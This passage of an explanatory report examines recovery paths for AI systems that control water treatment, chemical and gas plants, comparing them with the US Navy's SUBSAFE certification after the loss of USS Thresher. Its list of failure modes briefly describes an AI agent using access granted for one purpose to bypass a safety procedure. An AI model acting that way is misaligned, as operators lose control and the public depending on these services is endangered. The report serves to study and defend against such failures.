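# Designing Guaranteed Recovery Paths When AI Systems Control Critical Operations

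## AI in the control of critical operations, and what a recovery path is

Power grids, waterworks, hospitals and transport networks depend on computer-controlled machinery, and some operators now let artificial intelligence (AI) make some of the control decisions. If the AI fails, someone or something has to take over from it and keep the service going. A *recovery path* is the whole route from the failing AI to safe operation without it. To design one, engineers decide in advance how to detect the failure, what will take over, and how long that substitute can run the operation. To guarantee one, they also need evidence, before the AI goes into service, that the path will restore safe operation before serious harm occurs.

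### The machinery and its levels

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run physical equipment. An actuator is the part that moves something, such as a valve motor or a pump. *Toward `verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017) describes a scaled-down but fully working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. A sensor measures the water level in a tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that follows fixed rules. When the level passes a threshold, the PLC closes the valve that feeds the tank. If one PLC fails, another takes over, and if the readings indicate danger, the controller can shut the plant down. None of this involves AI, and fallbacks like these are long established in OT.

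Real sites have hundreds of such loops with layers of supervision on top, and the usual map of the layers is the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government bodies for cybersecurity, place present and possible uses of AI on that map in guidance they wrote with seven partner agencies:

| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
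| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process: control-room software and operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office work, analysis of exported plant data |

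Large language models mostly work at levels 4 and 5, where a mistake results in a faulty report. Predictive models mostly work at levels 0 to 3, and a mistake at level 1 can move a valve.

### Advising, setting targets, acting

How hard it is to remove an AI depends largely on what its output is allowed to change. Some systems only advise. *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* presents a learned policy for feeding a digester, the tank in which microbes break down sludge. The operator makes the decision and can ignore the policy if it fails.

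In other systems, the AI sets a target, such as a flow rate, and a conventional controller holds the process to it. This is usually a PID controller, which makes corrections based on the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. If the AI stops, the controller can keep holding the last target, which stays sensible until conditions change.

An AI that acts directly sends the valve position or pump command itself. When it stops, nothing controls the process until something else takes over. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that influences control this way, because problems can grow before operators notice them.

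Some companies are deliberately giving AI more control. In August 2024, the Korean firm SK ecoplant announced that its AI for water treatment plants and incinerators would choose and execute settings without operator intervention, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. Until then, the AI had only suggested settings to operators.

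### Four systems in service

The best-documented case in water is the Hwaseong treatment plant in South Korea, owned by the state water company K-water. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) lists eight processes under AI control, from intake to ozone treatment. The models recalculate valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules every one to five minutes. To dose coagulant, the chemical that makes fine dirt clump and sink, the AI reads the raw water's turbidity, acidity, temperature and conductivity, sorts the water into one of ten types, predicts a dose and applies it. Delegates from other Asian water utilities toured the plant in October 2024 and found the system in full operation with minimal human involvement in dosing, according to their training network, A1-HRD (2025).

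Shin does not say what takes over if the AI stops and gives no hard limits on the AI's outputs. A set of Korean slides on the plant, *AI and Digital Twin Water Treatment Plant*, has the only description of a fallback, in which duty operators step in when necessary and can run the AI selectively. How good that fallback is depends on the process. The same slides show ordinary feedback control holding the chlorine in the finished water at its target of 0.8 parts per million, so a simple controller can do that job. No simple formula sets the coagulant dose, and in the older method an operator uses a laboratory test and a reference table. By Shin's account, that method takes more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water.

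*Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from the international infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, lists as a benefit that the system "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". This conflicts with the slides, where manual intervention is the only fallback described, and the plant would need that fallback most in a crisis. It is also unclear how widely the system has been rolled out. Shin presents it as established at 43 plants, while Blue Dot Network refers to projected savings from expanding it to 43 plants.

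Daejeon, a second Korean city, has given an AI a narrower task. At the city's Wolpyeong plant, the AI sets and controls the coagulant dose on its own, with full operation scheduled from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. The city expected to use about 5% less coagulant. Its announcement doesn't mention dose limits or a fallback.

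Industry has the longest record. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, an AI from the automation company Yokogawa controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the companies introduced it. The AI learned by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) on a simulator the companies had built from plant data. For six months it only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted, before it was allowed to control the valves directly. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product, and it has now been in routine use for more than four years. Fixed rules limit its commands, the older alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous actions) stay active, and operators can switch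 it off and return to conventional control. This is the companies' own account, since Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage and the claim of four years without model-related problems comes from an ENEOS manager, but it is far more specific about recovery than anything from the water plants.

Returning to "conventional control" at Yokkaichi depends on operators' skill. The companies chose this column because conventional controllers could not handle it, and before the AI, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa (2023) describes this work as relying on the judgement of experienced staff. Operators presumably get little practice at it now, and in the same announcement an ENEOS director names the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's severe challenges.

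The newest of the four is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reported in October 2025 that several coordinated AI agents directly control the unit that uses a solvent to strip acid gases from raw natural gas. Yokogawa tied the agents into the plant's production control system so that the existing safety functions still apply. That system is the obvious fallback, though the companies did not describe how control would transfer to it. They reported 10% to 15% lower solvent and steam use and markedly less manual intervention, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

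Many similar-sounding announcements describe plans, research projects or product launches. Busan's AI purification plant is planned for completion in 2029, according to the City of Busan. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* describes a US research project that is about to begin testing machine-learning control of wastewater disinfection. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* reports savings of 15% to 25%, but these are the vendor's figures from a product launch.

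Electric utilities use AI mainly to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). Outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. AI's role may not stay this limited. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that early adopters are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure, which would leave people fewer chances to intervene in time or to reverse course.

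### How an AI controller fails

A recovery path has to cope with at least six kinds of failure:

- In a sudden loss, the AI stops answering. A server crashes, a network link drops, or the computation takes longer than the process can wait.
- In a silent error, the AI goes on answering promptly and plausibly, and the answer is wrong. Language models can invent data outright, and CISA and ASD's ACSC write that such models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions in OT.
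- Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the plant, or what flows into it, moves away from the data that trained the model. It is a risk and no certainty: Yokogawa reports that the ENEOS model stayed usable after maintenance work had modified the plant.
- An attacker can compromise the AI by tampering with its data, its model or the software around it. Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos and so has a product to sell here, reports that one hostile group spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure.
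- An AI agent can take an unauthorised action, using access that it has for one purpose to do something nobody approved, such as bypassing a safety procedure. CISA and ASD's ACSC want logs to record the AI under an identity of its own, which lets investigators separate its actions from those of staff.
- The supplier can withdraw the AI. Lee asks what happens to a plant if a market correction makes an AI application or its data unavailable overnight.

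Silent error by an AI is harder to recover from than loss of the AI, and the difference can be measured in a controller for a reservoir's sluice gate. *Combined Particle Swarm Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Water Level Control* describes a watchdog program that times the AI's answers and switches to a PID controller if an answer is invalid or takes more than 50 milliseconds. The gate cannot move faster than 0.03 metres per second, whatever the AI commands, so it can travel at most 1.5 millimetres in the 50 milliseconds it takes to notice a loss.

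Suppose instead that the AI promptly sends a valid command to open the gate when it should stay shut. Neither the timer nor the validity check reacts. The watchdog also monitors performance, which may reveal the mistake, but only once the water level has started to go wrong. If detection takes a minute, the gate can move 1.8 metres in that time. The speed limit allows time to respond in both cases, but detecting this error uses up far more of it.

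More sensitive monitoring helps, but it also raises more false alarms. Suppose an AI makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of good decisions. Operators would face about three false alarms a day, or over a thousand a year. If the AI makes one dangerous silent error a year, they have to pick it out from among those thousand, and each time it is easy to assume that the AI is right again.

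The fallback also starts from whatever conditions the error has created. After a wrong coagulant dose, badly treated water is already in the basins when the operator takes over, and correcting the dose does not fix that water. To know how much is affected, staff have to find out when the error began, but an expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them.

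Drift is also hard to notice because it happens gradually, and a capable attacker will try to make a compromised system look as if it is running normally. A supplier's withdrawal of the AI is easy to notice, but it may be permanent.

### The recovery path, step by step

The *fallback* is what runs the operation once the AI no longer does, whether that is a simpler controller, human operators, or both. A *takeover* is the transfer of control from the AI to human operators. *Degraded operation* means running at a reduced but acceptable level of service under the fallback. At Hwaseong, that would mean reacting more slowly to muddy water and, based on K-water's reported savings, using about 4% more chemicals.

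A *safe state* is a condition the operation can stay in without serious harm for a stated length of time. The Singapore testbed can protect itself by shutting down, but a city waterworks that shuts down is safe only until its storage tanks run low. For plants that can always shut down, *Toward `verifying' a Water Treatment System* examines how often the shutdown will trigger instead of whether a safety violation is possible, but in an essential service, frequent shutdowns are themselves a failure.

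A recovery path has five steps, illustrated here by an AI that has begun adding too little coagulant at a water treatment plant.

1. Detect. An instrument or a person notices that something is wrong. The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the AI, for instance a turbidity meter after the settling basin or a sample in the laboratory.
2. Decide. A fixed rule or a named person concludes that the AI must go. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds in advance for going back to non-AI systems, which spares a night shift from arguing the point while the water gets worse.
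3. Remove the AI's control. The dosing pumps must stop accepting its commands. A stop request that the AI's own software has to process may be enough after an honest mistake, but not after a compromise, so the block belongs in equipment that the AI cannot change.
4. Transfer. The fallback takes hold of the pumps, starting from their actual settings and the actual state of the water. An operator who has not been following the process needs time to learn both.
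5. Sustain. The fallback keeps the water safe until the AI returns or a replacement arrives. That may take an hour or, after a supplier's withdrawal, many months, with enough trained people on every shift.

The plant's *time budget* is the time between the start of the failure, when the dose goes wrong, and serious harm. It includes any time that passes before somebody notices. The fallback must be running the plant safely before the time budget runs out, and this can't be guaranteed if even one of the path's five steps has never been tried.

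The US Navy has worked on the same problem since 1963 through SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies both that a submarine is watertight and that it can recover if it floods anyway. SUBSAFE is a useful model for AI-run plants because their operators publish a good deal about how well the AI performs but little about how they would run the plant without it.

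## How the US Navy certifies that a submarine can recover

The Navy created SUBSAFE after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died. Thresher was the first of a new class that could reportedly dive to 1,300 feet, nearly twice as deep as the Navy's earlier post-war designs. Something went wrong near that depth, and every means of getting back to the surface failed.

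### The loss of USS Thresher

The exact cause is unknown, but Congress heard the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints (pipe connections sealed with a melted silver alloy) that had to withstand full sea pressure. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers inspected 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been substandard.

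The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to blow the main ballast tanks, using compressed air to force out seawater and make the submarine lighter. Moisture in the air pipes froze and choked the airflow, and the weight of the incoming water pulled the submarine down.

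A volunteer research team later sued the Navy for the records of its court of inquiry and published an analysis with the U.S. Naval Institute. According to the analysis, the crew had few means of recovery. The pumps moved hardly any water against the pressure at 1,300 feet. The ballast system could offset only minor flooding, and before the accident the Navy had tested such systems for just a few seconds at shallow depth. When the court ordered a longer test on a sister ship, ice formed on strainers in the air pipes. The strainers were meant to keep dirt out of the valves, and Thresher's crew had checked that they were in place before going to sea.

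According to another article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy's engineers knew that the ballast system could not lift a flooding submarine from near its maximum depth, so propulsion was the only real means of recovery. But propulsion depended on electricity. The reactor's coolant pumps were running at high speed so that the submarine could accelerate upwards in an emergency. The battery could have powered them at low speed, but at high speed they needed the steam-driven generators. If the generators stopped, the pumps stopped and the reactor shut down.

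Even after a shutdown, the reactor held enough heat to make steam for the trip to the surface. The Navy had a procedure for using this heat, but had not approved the procedure for general use.

According to this account, one leak both made the submarine heavy and took away its main means of recovery. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, meaning a single event that disables both a system and its fallback.

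A rival account has no flood in it. In 1963 Bruce Rule analysed the recordings of the Sound Surveillance System, a secret network of listening devices on the sea floor. He gives this timeline in a letter to the Navy, NavSource's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*:

| Time | Event, according to Rule |
|---|---|
| 09:09 | The power supply from a main electrical bus becomes unstable |
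| 09:10 | The crew first try to blow the ballast tanks |
| 09:11 | The bus fails, the coolant pumps stop and the reactor shuts down |
| 09:13 | Thresher reports "minor difficulties" to its escort ship, and the crew try the ballast tanks again |
| 09:17 | A last message includes the number 900, which Rule reads as 900 feet below the planned depth |
| 09:18 | The hull collapses at about 2,400 feet |

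Rule argues that a pipe bursting at 1,300 feet would have been far too loud for anyone to talk over, and that no crew would have called it a minor difficulty. The court had seen this demonstrated in a dry dock, where a water jet at the same pressure hit electronic equipment with great force and noise. The sea-floor system picked up no such noise. Thresher's escort heard the ballast blow and the hull collapse but no major flooding, as the U.S. Naval Institute has also reported.

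This is good evidence against a burst pipe, but weaker evidence against a slow leak. The same article estimates that Thresher was about 20,000 pounds too heavy as it passed 1,300 feet, probably from some combination of leakage and failure to pump out water on the way down. Rule's timeline also allows for earlier trouble, because the crew began to blow the tanks about a minute before the bus failed. He thinks they had already lost propulsion because the power was unstable.

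The court did not trust the recordings. *55 Years After Thresher Disaster, Navy Still Keeps Secrets on Sub Loss* (2018) reports Rule's claim that two Navy commanders tried to make him change his testimony. The Day's *Experts* reports that members of Congress investigating the accident heard nothing about the recordings in their public hearings. The Navy still maintains that a pipe failed first.

In both accounts, the reactor shut down and the ballast system froze. If Rule is right, the case for certifying recovery is even stronger, since a power failure alone was enough to sink a watertight submarine. In either account, the crew had little time. Rule's timeline puts about seven minutes between the reactor's shutdown and the hull's collapse. In a drill at the pier before the voyage, Thresher's crew had taken 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak in the engine room.

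### A narrow purpose and a boundary

The Navy created SUBSAFE in June 1963 and issued its certification criterion that December. It changed the criterion 37 times before turning it into a manual in 1974, and that manual still governs the programme.

SUBSAFE covers only watertightness and recovery. *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety* (McKnight, 2019) quotes Sullivan as saying, "Flooding and flooding recovery; that's it." Other Navy programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE is not meant to ensure that the submarine completes its mission, though Sullivan told Congress that it improves the odds as a side benefit.

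A drawback of SUBSAFE's narrow scope is that it excludes electrical hazards. If an electrical fault did sink Thresher, the programme still wouldn't cover that fault today, though it would cover the ballast system that froze. Working recovery equipment can therefore save a submarine from some failures that SUBSAFE doesn't try to prevent.

The Navy promises "maximum reasonable assurance", which is not a probability. NASA (2002), whose staff spent months studying SUBSAFE for lessons they could use in human space flight, found that the Navy made little use of probabilistic risk assessment. The Navy relies instead on fixed requirements, built up over generations of submarines, and on proof that each one has been met. The assurance is "maximum" in practice because a programme manager may not trade a safety requirement against cost or schedule, but it is only "reasonable" because certainty is impossible.

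This kind of assurance is only as good as the requirements. Thresher's strainers were in the right place, so a check only for their presence would have passed them. The extended test on the sister ship exposed the problem because it used the equipment for its real purpose for longer than a few seconds.

The strict rules apply within the *certification boundary*, the set of parts whose failure could cause flooding or prevent recovery from it. The boundary includes the pressure hull, the systems that contain seawater or are exposed to it, and the systems the crew needs to return to the surface. The manual defines the boundary, and Boundary Books show it in diagrams for each class of submarine, so workers can check whether a part is inside it. The boundary also includes less obvious parts, such as the trash disposal unit, which auditors may examine in depth.

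Sullivan said that the Navy had redrawn the SUBSAFE boundary as submarines became better at recovering and as the Navy gained tighter control over materials. Within the boundary, the Navy generally tells contractors both what to achieve and how to do it, but they have more freedom on work outside the SUBSAFE and nuclear boundaries.

### Proof for every part

The Navy certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing of everything inside the boundary. Thresher had fallen short on several of these. *SUBSAFE* (Lloyd, 2006), a briefing for NASA managers, reports that investigators concluded the ballast blow's design was faulty, joints were poorly bonded, ultrasonic inspection was inadequate, and vital equipment was hard to reach in an emergency.

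Engineers check design specifications and drawings against the SUBSAFE requirements before anyone builds from them. Material control runs from the purchase contract through delivery, storage and installation. Shipyards analyse critical metals when they arrive, and just before installing a part, a worker can look up its markings in a Navy database to confirm that it is certified. Fabrication and testing follow written procedures, and only Navy-approved organisations may do the work.

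All of this must produce *objective quality evidence*, the records that prove a requirement was met. NASA gives the Navy's definition as any statement of fact, in numbers or words, about the quality of a product or service, based on observations, measurements or tests that others can verify. Typical examples are weld records, pressure test results, and forms on which workers enter readings and sign for them. A second party reviews the evidence, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the submarine.

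Without it the Navy will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. The need for this rule is clear from Thresher's records, which were so poor that the court of inquiry struggled to work out which joints had ever had a pressure test. A joint with no record might be sound, but nobody can tell it apart from a bad one. Records can also be forged, and Schaffer (2015), in *The US Navy's Submarine Safety Standards*, told a conference that at least one supplier of submarine parts had done so.

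### From the shipyard to the open sea

A new submarine earns its certificate in stages, and several of them correct something that went wrong on Thresher.

1. The construction contract imposes the SUBSAFE requirements, and the shipyard collects evidence as it builds.
2. Auditors examine that evidence and a sample of the installed equipment. The final audit normally takes place four to six weeks before the crew first runs the ship alone. The yard must settle certain findings before the next stage can start.
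3. In a "fast cruise", the crew operates the submarine by itself while it is still tied to the pier, with no outside contact. Thresher's fast cruise had shipyard workers aboard and had to stop when key equipment broke down, including valves in the ballast blow system.
4. The submarine goes to sea for trials that approach its limits in small steps. Thresher's plan began with a quick two-hour deep dive and left the slower, more controlled dive for later. Its captain and second-in-command, both new to deep-diving submarines, had written the plan, and no senior officer had reviewed it.
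5. After successful trials, the Navy reviews the evidence again before it authorises unrestricted operations.

The certificate covers the condition of the ship but not the crew's ability to carry out a recovery, which the Navy tests separately alongside certification. The manual does include some requirements for human use of the equipment, including in an emergency.

### Keeping the certificate valid

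Any repair could undo what the Navy has certified, so work inside the boundary after certification follows a procedure called *re-entry control* if it changes or might change the approved configuration. The procedure also covers each component during construction, as soon as the component passes its first inspection before testing.

Suppose a valve on a seawater pipe needs a new seal. An authorized person approves a written plan that identifies the job and the standard it must meet. The worker follows the instructions and signs for the work. A tester checks the valve and signs for the result. Someone who did not do the job then reviews the paperwork for gaps, and the re-entry stays open until every required certification is correct and complete. The Navy then has a certified valve again and the names of everyone who approved, performed and tested the repair.

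Parts also deteriorate when nobody touches them. The Navy learned this in 1969, when it received a request to run USS Queenfish for an extra year before its overhaul. Tests and inspections gave surprisingly poor results, according to Lloyd, and the Navy concluded that SUBSAFE's controls were not strong enough. It added periodic inspections, each with a card that sets out when, where and how to perform it, what counts as a pass, and how to record the result. The crew can do some inspections at sea or in port, while others need a shipyard.

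A submarine that misses an inspection may have to stay on the surface unless headquarters grants a waiver. One that loses its certification is not allowed to submerge until it is recertified, according to *Naval sea systems command submarine safety (SUBSAFE) program* (Sullivan, Iwanowicz and colleagues, 2005). The Navy can enforce such a strict rule because a submarine on the surface is safe, at least from flooding at depth.

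A submarine can collect several waivers, and faults that are acceptable one by one can add up to a dangerous condition. *Engineering and Technical Oversight* (2019), a chapter in the manual for the Navy's shipbuilding supervisors, therefore requires an aggregate review, in which engineers look at all the temporary defects and postponed jobs together before a key event such as sea trials. The chapter comes from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships.

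### Auditing the ship and auditing the organisation

A *certification audit* checks whether a particular submarine is fit to go to sea. It takes place after construction and after any major maintenance period, generally one longer than six months. Auditors check a broad sample of the work. After major maintenance, they also choose at least three critical components, such as a cut in the pressure hull or a ballast blow valve, and trace each one through its records in depth. After shorter maintenance, the fleet and the shipyard's own quality staff audit the work instead.

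A *functional audit* judges whether an organisation's procedures can produce parts worth certifying. Auditors visit a shipyard, an engineering office or NAVSEA's own headquarters and watch work in progress. Schaffer, then deputy director of the Navy's submarine safety office, said that each company or yard authorised to do repair and maintenance work aboard submarines is audited this way every two years and stays on the Navy's list only if the results are satisfactory. Each organisation also audits itself beforehand and can compare its findings with the Navy's.

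An audit of the ship can find a bad weld even when the yard's procedures are sound, and an audit of the yard can find slipping standards that don't show up in one ship's records. Both audits depend on sampling. The 145 joints tested on Thresher were also a sample, and the mistake there was to stop testing after the results came back bad.

### Three offices that can each say no

According to the research team's analysis, the shipyard stopped at 145 joints to avoid further delay. The people weighing the risk were also responsible for delivering the submarine. Senior officers reasoned that a joint must be sound if it had survived more than 40 trips to full depth, shock testing and a pressure test, but joints of this type had already failed in systems that had passed a pressure test.

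SUBSAFE now divides these responsibilities among three offices at NAVSEA:

- The technical authority owns the requirements. Its engineers set the standards, and only they, or people to whom they have formally delegated the power, can approve an exception.
- Programme management builds and maintains the submarines. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and also for meeting requirements that he or she has no power to change.
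- The submarine safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work.

When a submarine is ready, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with the other two offices present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop the process until the Navy resolves the problem it has raised. The official must also hear dissenting opinions before signing. NASA's team summed up the arrangement as "no certification, no submarine", and thought this made the safety office relatively immune to budget pressure.

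The safety office is more independent for new submarines, where it and the programme manager report up separate chains of command. For submarines already in service, both belong to the same directorate, and in 2003 the head of that directorate was also the certifying official after major maintenance. NASA nevertheless accepted that the safety office kept its independence. But since everyone involved with in-service submarines has the same boss, the protection there comes from the formal power to stop certification.

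Sullivan also described how the Navy tries to keep people from forgetting the accident. Every year, headquarters staff watch a video about Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the trainer reminds them that people were dying as it happened. By 2015, the annual training covered everyone from entry-level workers to three-star admirals, and all had to pass an exam. Schaffer's slides show guest speakers at the anniversaries, including the daughter of one of Thresher's crew and an officer who was on duty at a shipyard when the news came in.

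The emotional force is deliberate. In his 2019 lecture, Sullivan argued that success makes organisations complacent, because after a couple of generations their leaders never lived through the disaster. SUBSAFE itself became lax in the 1980s, and it had no independent safety office until 1985.

### When software took over the steering

For its first decades, SUBSAFE dealt mainly with hulls, pipes, valves and other mechanical equipment. Then the Navy put computers between the crew and the surfaces that steer the submarine, a design called *fly-by-wire*, a term from aviation. USS Seawolf had a limited version, in which computers drove the steering and diving system but the crew could disconnect them and go back to a traditional hydraulic system. The later Virginia class was the first to rely primarily on fly-by-wire.

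The steering and diving equipment was already inside the SUBSAFE boundary, and the Navy had to decide how to certify the software that would operate it. A weld record can show that a joint matches its design, but software that matches its design can still give a dangerous command if the design is wrong. A software update can also change how the submarine behaves without any change to its hardware.

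The Navy was still developing its approach when NASA's team saw it in 2002. A group that included the technical authority, the safety office and the programme manager had written ten rules for critical functions such as flood control, manoeuvring and the emergency ballast blow. The overarching rule was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew. The Navy was also surveying the aviation industry, which had more experience with the technology.

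In 2004 the Navy issued a separate manual for certifying fly-by-wire ship control. NAVSEA describes the new programme as an addition to the traditional certifications, and it borrows their central phrase: it should give maximum reasonable assurance that the control system will neither cause a casualty nor prevent the ship from recovering from flooding or a jammed control surface. (A "casualty" here is an emergency aboard the ship.) It differs from SUBSAFE in what it requires people to examine:

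- It covers the software that performs safety-critical functions and the electronics that run it, down to individual pieces of data. The Navy calls these parts "submarine flight critical components".
- It covers how engineers design, develop and test the software, as well as the finished system.
- It requires the system to operate safely after the initial design and after every later change.

It also treats the controller as something that could cause an emergency or interfere with the response to one. Unlike a stuck ballast valve, which is a passive obstacle, a steering computer can drive the submarine down while the crew is trying to bring it up.

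The shipbuilder Electric Boat had its own methods for checking such software before the manual appeared. It asked suppliers for hazard analyses, held peer reviews of all software products, and traced possible accidents back to combinations of faults. Navy laboratories checked the critical ship-control software independently, but they worked within the team responsible for the ship control system and did not report separately to higher management. SUBSAFE imposes a stronger separation for certification.

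Software still influences the crew when they are in command. Schaffer's 2015 slides list among their recent lessons that humans are still in the loop and that "computer behavior drives human response". An officer with full authority to override the steering computer may still wait too long, or move the controls the wrong way, if the computer's behaviour misleads them about what the submarine is doing.

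## What the Navy's safety record does and does not show

Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. It has since lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard and was not SUBSAFE certified. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine. Sullivan gave Congress these figures in 2003, and a Navy news article by Scott (2022), *Recognizing SUBSAFE Excellence*, reported no further accident on that scale. No later loss had come to light as of 2026.

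At the old rate of about one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines in the 63 years after Thresher. If losses happened at random at that rate, the chance of one or none would be about one in 60 million, so something clearly made American submarines safer. But the Navy also switched from diesel to nuclear submarines, fought no more wars like the Second World War, and gained decades of experience, any of which could have reduced losses too.

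### How much credit SUBSAFE deserves

The count depends on what qualifies as a loss. Cox (2018) explains in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* that some submarines sank before entering service, some sank after leaving it, and some returned to service after salvage. Sullivan's figure of one loss since 1963 leaves out USS Guitarro, which flooded and sank at a shipyard pier in 1969 while still under construction. It also leaves out USS Miami, which the Navy retired after an arson fire in 2012 because repairs would have cost more than $700 million.

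Sullivan did not name his sixteen submarines. The veterans' group Perch Base lists peacetime losses by cause, and its list is shorter:

| Cause of loss in peacetime | 1915 to 1963 | Since Thresher |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 4 | 0 |
| Running aground | 1 | 0 |
| Material or operational failure | 5 | 0 |
| Unknown | 1 | 1 (Scorpion) |

SUBSAFE is mainly aimed at material failures, but it does not cover all of them. USS Cochino, for example, sank in 1949 after an electrical fire and battery explosions. If the unexplained loss of USS O-9 on a deep test dive in 1941 was caused by flooding, about five of the eleven earlier losses were of the kind SUBSAFE tries to prevent. Two of those five, S-5 and Squalus, flooded through the main air intake, which supplied the large amount of air their diesel engines needed. A nuclear submarine's main engines do not need that air supply.

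Losses from collisions and groundings also stopped, although SUBSAFE does nothing to keep a submarine from hitting things, which is a strong reason not to give the programme all the credit. Nuclear submarines spend less time on the surface, where three of the four collisions happened in the 1920s. Better recovery may still have played a part, because the table leaves out submarines that survived a collision.

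Wartime accidents probably raise the old average as well. Perch Base lists eleven peacetime losses up to 1963, so Sullivan's other five must have happened in wartime or met different criteria. Cox attributes at least six of the 52 American submarine losses in the Second World War to accidents, four of them groundings.

A fairer baseline is the period between that war and SUBSAFE. On Eternal Patrol, a website that commemorates lost submariners, lists three losses in those years: Cochino in 1949, Stickleback in 1958 and Thresher in 1963. At that rate, about one every six years, the Navy would have lost 11 more by now. It has done much better than that, but it blames only one of the three losses, Thresher's, on a failed pipe. Fire destroyed Cochino, and a collision sank Stickleback.

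One such loss in 18 years, followed by none in 63, is weak evidence on its own that the risk fell. Even if the risk had never changed, a single loss would fall in the first 18 of those 81 years about 22% of the time. The Navy also created SUBSAFE because of that loss, so the period before the program was certain to end with one.

Sullivan's figures also don't divide losses by time at sea, as a proper accident rate would. NASA recorded a fall in production from five new submarines a year to one every two years, and a smaller fleet has fewer chances to lose a submarine. But halving the time at sea would only cut the expected losses from 11 to about five or six. The Navy also uses each submarine heavily. San Francisco completed more than 1,000 dives and travelled 1.2 million nautical miles in 35 years, according to *Pride Runs Deep* (Stroop, 2016).

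Russia's record is a poor comparison for judging SUBSAFE. By Cox's list, the Soviet and Russian navies lost six submarines in operation between 1970 and 2000, while the US Navy lost none. Fires or explosions destroyed four of the six, including Kursk, and a collision sank another. Only K-429, which sank on a test dive in 1983, resembles Thresher. The difference in losses therefore has more to do with fire, weapons and seamanship than with the hazards SUBSAFE covers. A fair test would need a navy with similar submarines, training and money but no such programme, and the Soviet navy differed from the American one in too many ways.

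There is no good comparison within the US fleet either. Scott dates SUBSAFE's full implementation to 1968, after which no uncertified fleet remained to compare with the certified one. Scorpion was the only uncertified submarine lost during the transition, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. Cox is less certain, since neither of the Navy's two inquiries settled on a cause. If Sullivan is right, Scorpion's loss is not evidence that SUBSAFE works.

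SUBSAFE probably deserves a real share of the credit, since it corrected specific faults that the Navy found after Thresher. The size of that share is impossible to work out from the number of sinkings.

### Fewer floods or better recovery

A submarine sinks from flooding only if a dangerous flood starts and the crew fail to recover. The rate of loss is therefore the rate of dangerous floods multiplied by the fraction of recovery attempts that fail.

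Suppose a fleet has one dangerous flood every ten years and half of these floods sink the submarine, so it loses one submarine every 20 years. If better welding cuts floods to one a century, the fleet loses one every 200 years. If welding stays the same but recovery fails only 5% of the time, it also loses one every 200 years. The loss record is the same in both cases, but in the first, recovery still fails half the time.

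Only a count of the floods that crews survived could separate the effect of prevention from the effect of recovery, and the Navy's published loss figures don't include that count. The reforms after Thresher dealt with both. On the recovery side, a U.S. Navy history notes that Thresher had no system for quickly shutting off every sea-connected pipe by remote control, and that nothing ensured the air for its ballast tanks was dry.

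The best public evidence on recovery comes from two submarines that hit the sea floor and survived.

#### USS San Francisco, 2005

On 8 January 2005, the submarine USS San Francisco was running at full speed, 525 feet down, when it hit an underwater mountain about 360 nautical miles southeast of Guam. Its speed dropped from about 33 knots to 4 almost at once. One of the 137 people aboard died, and 97 others were injured.

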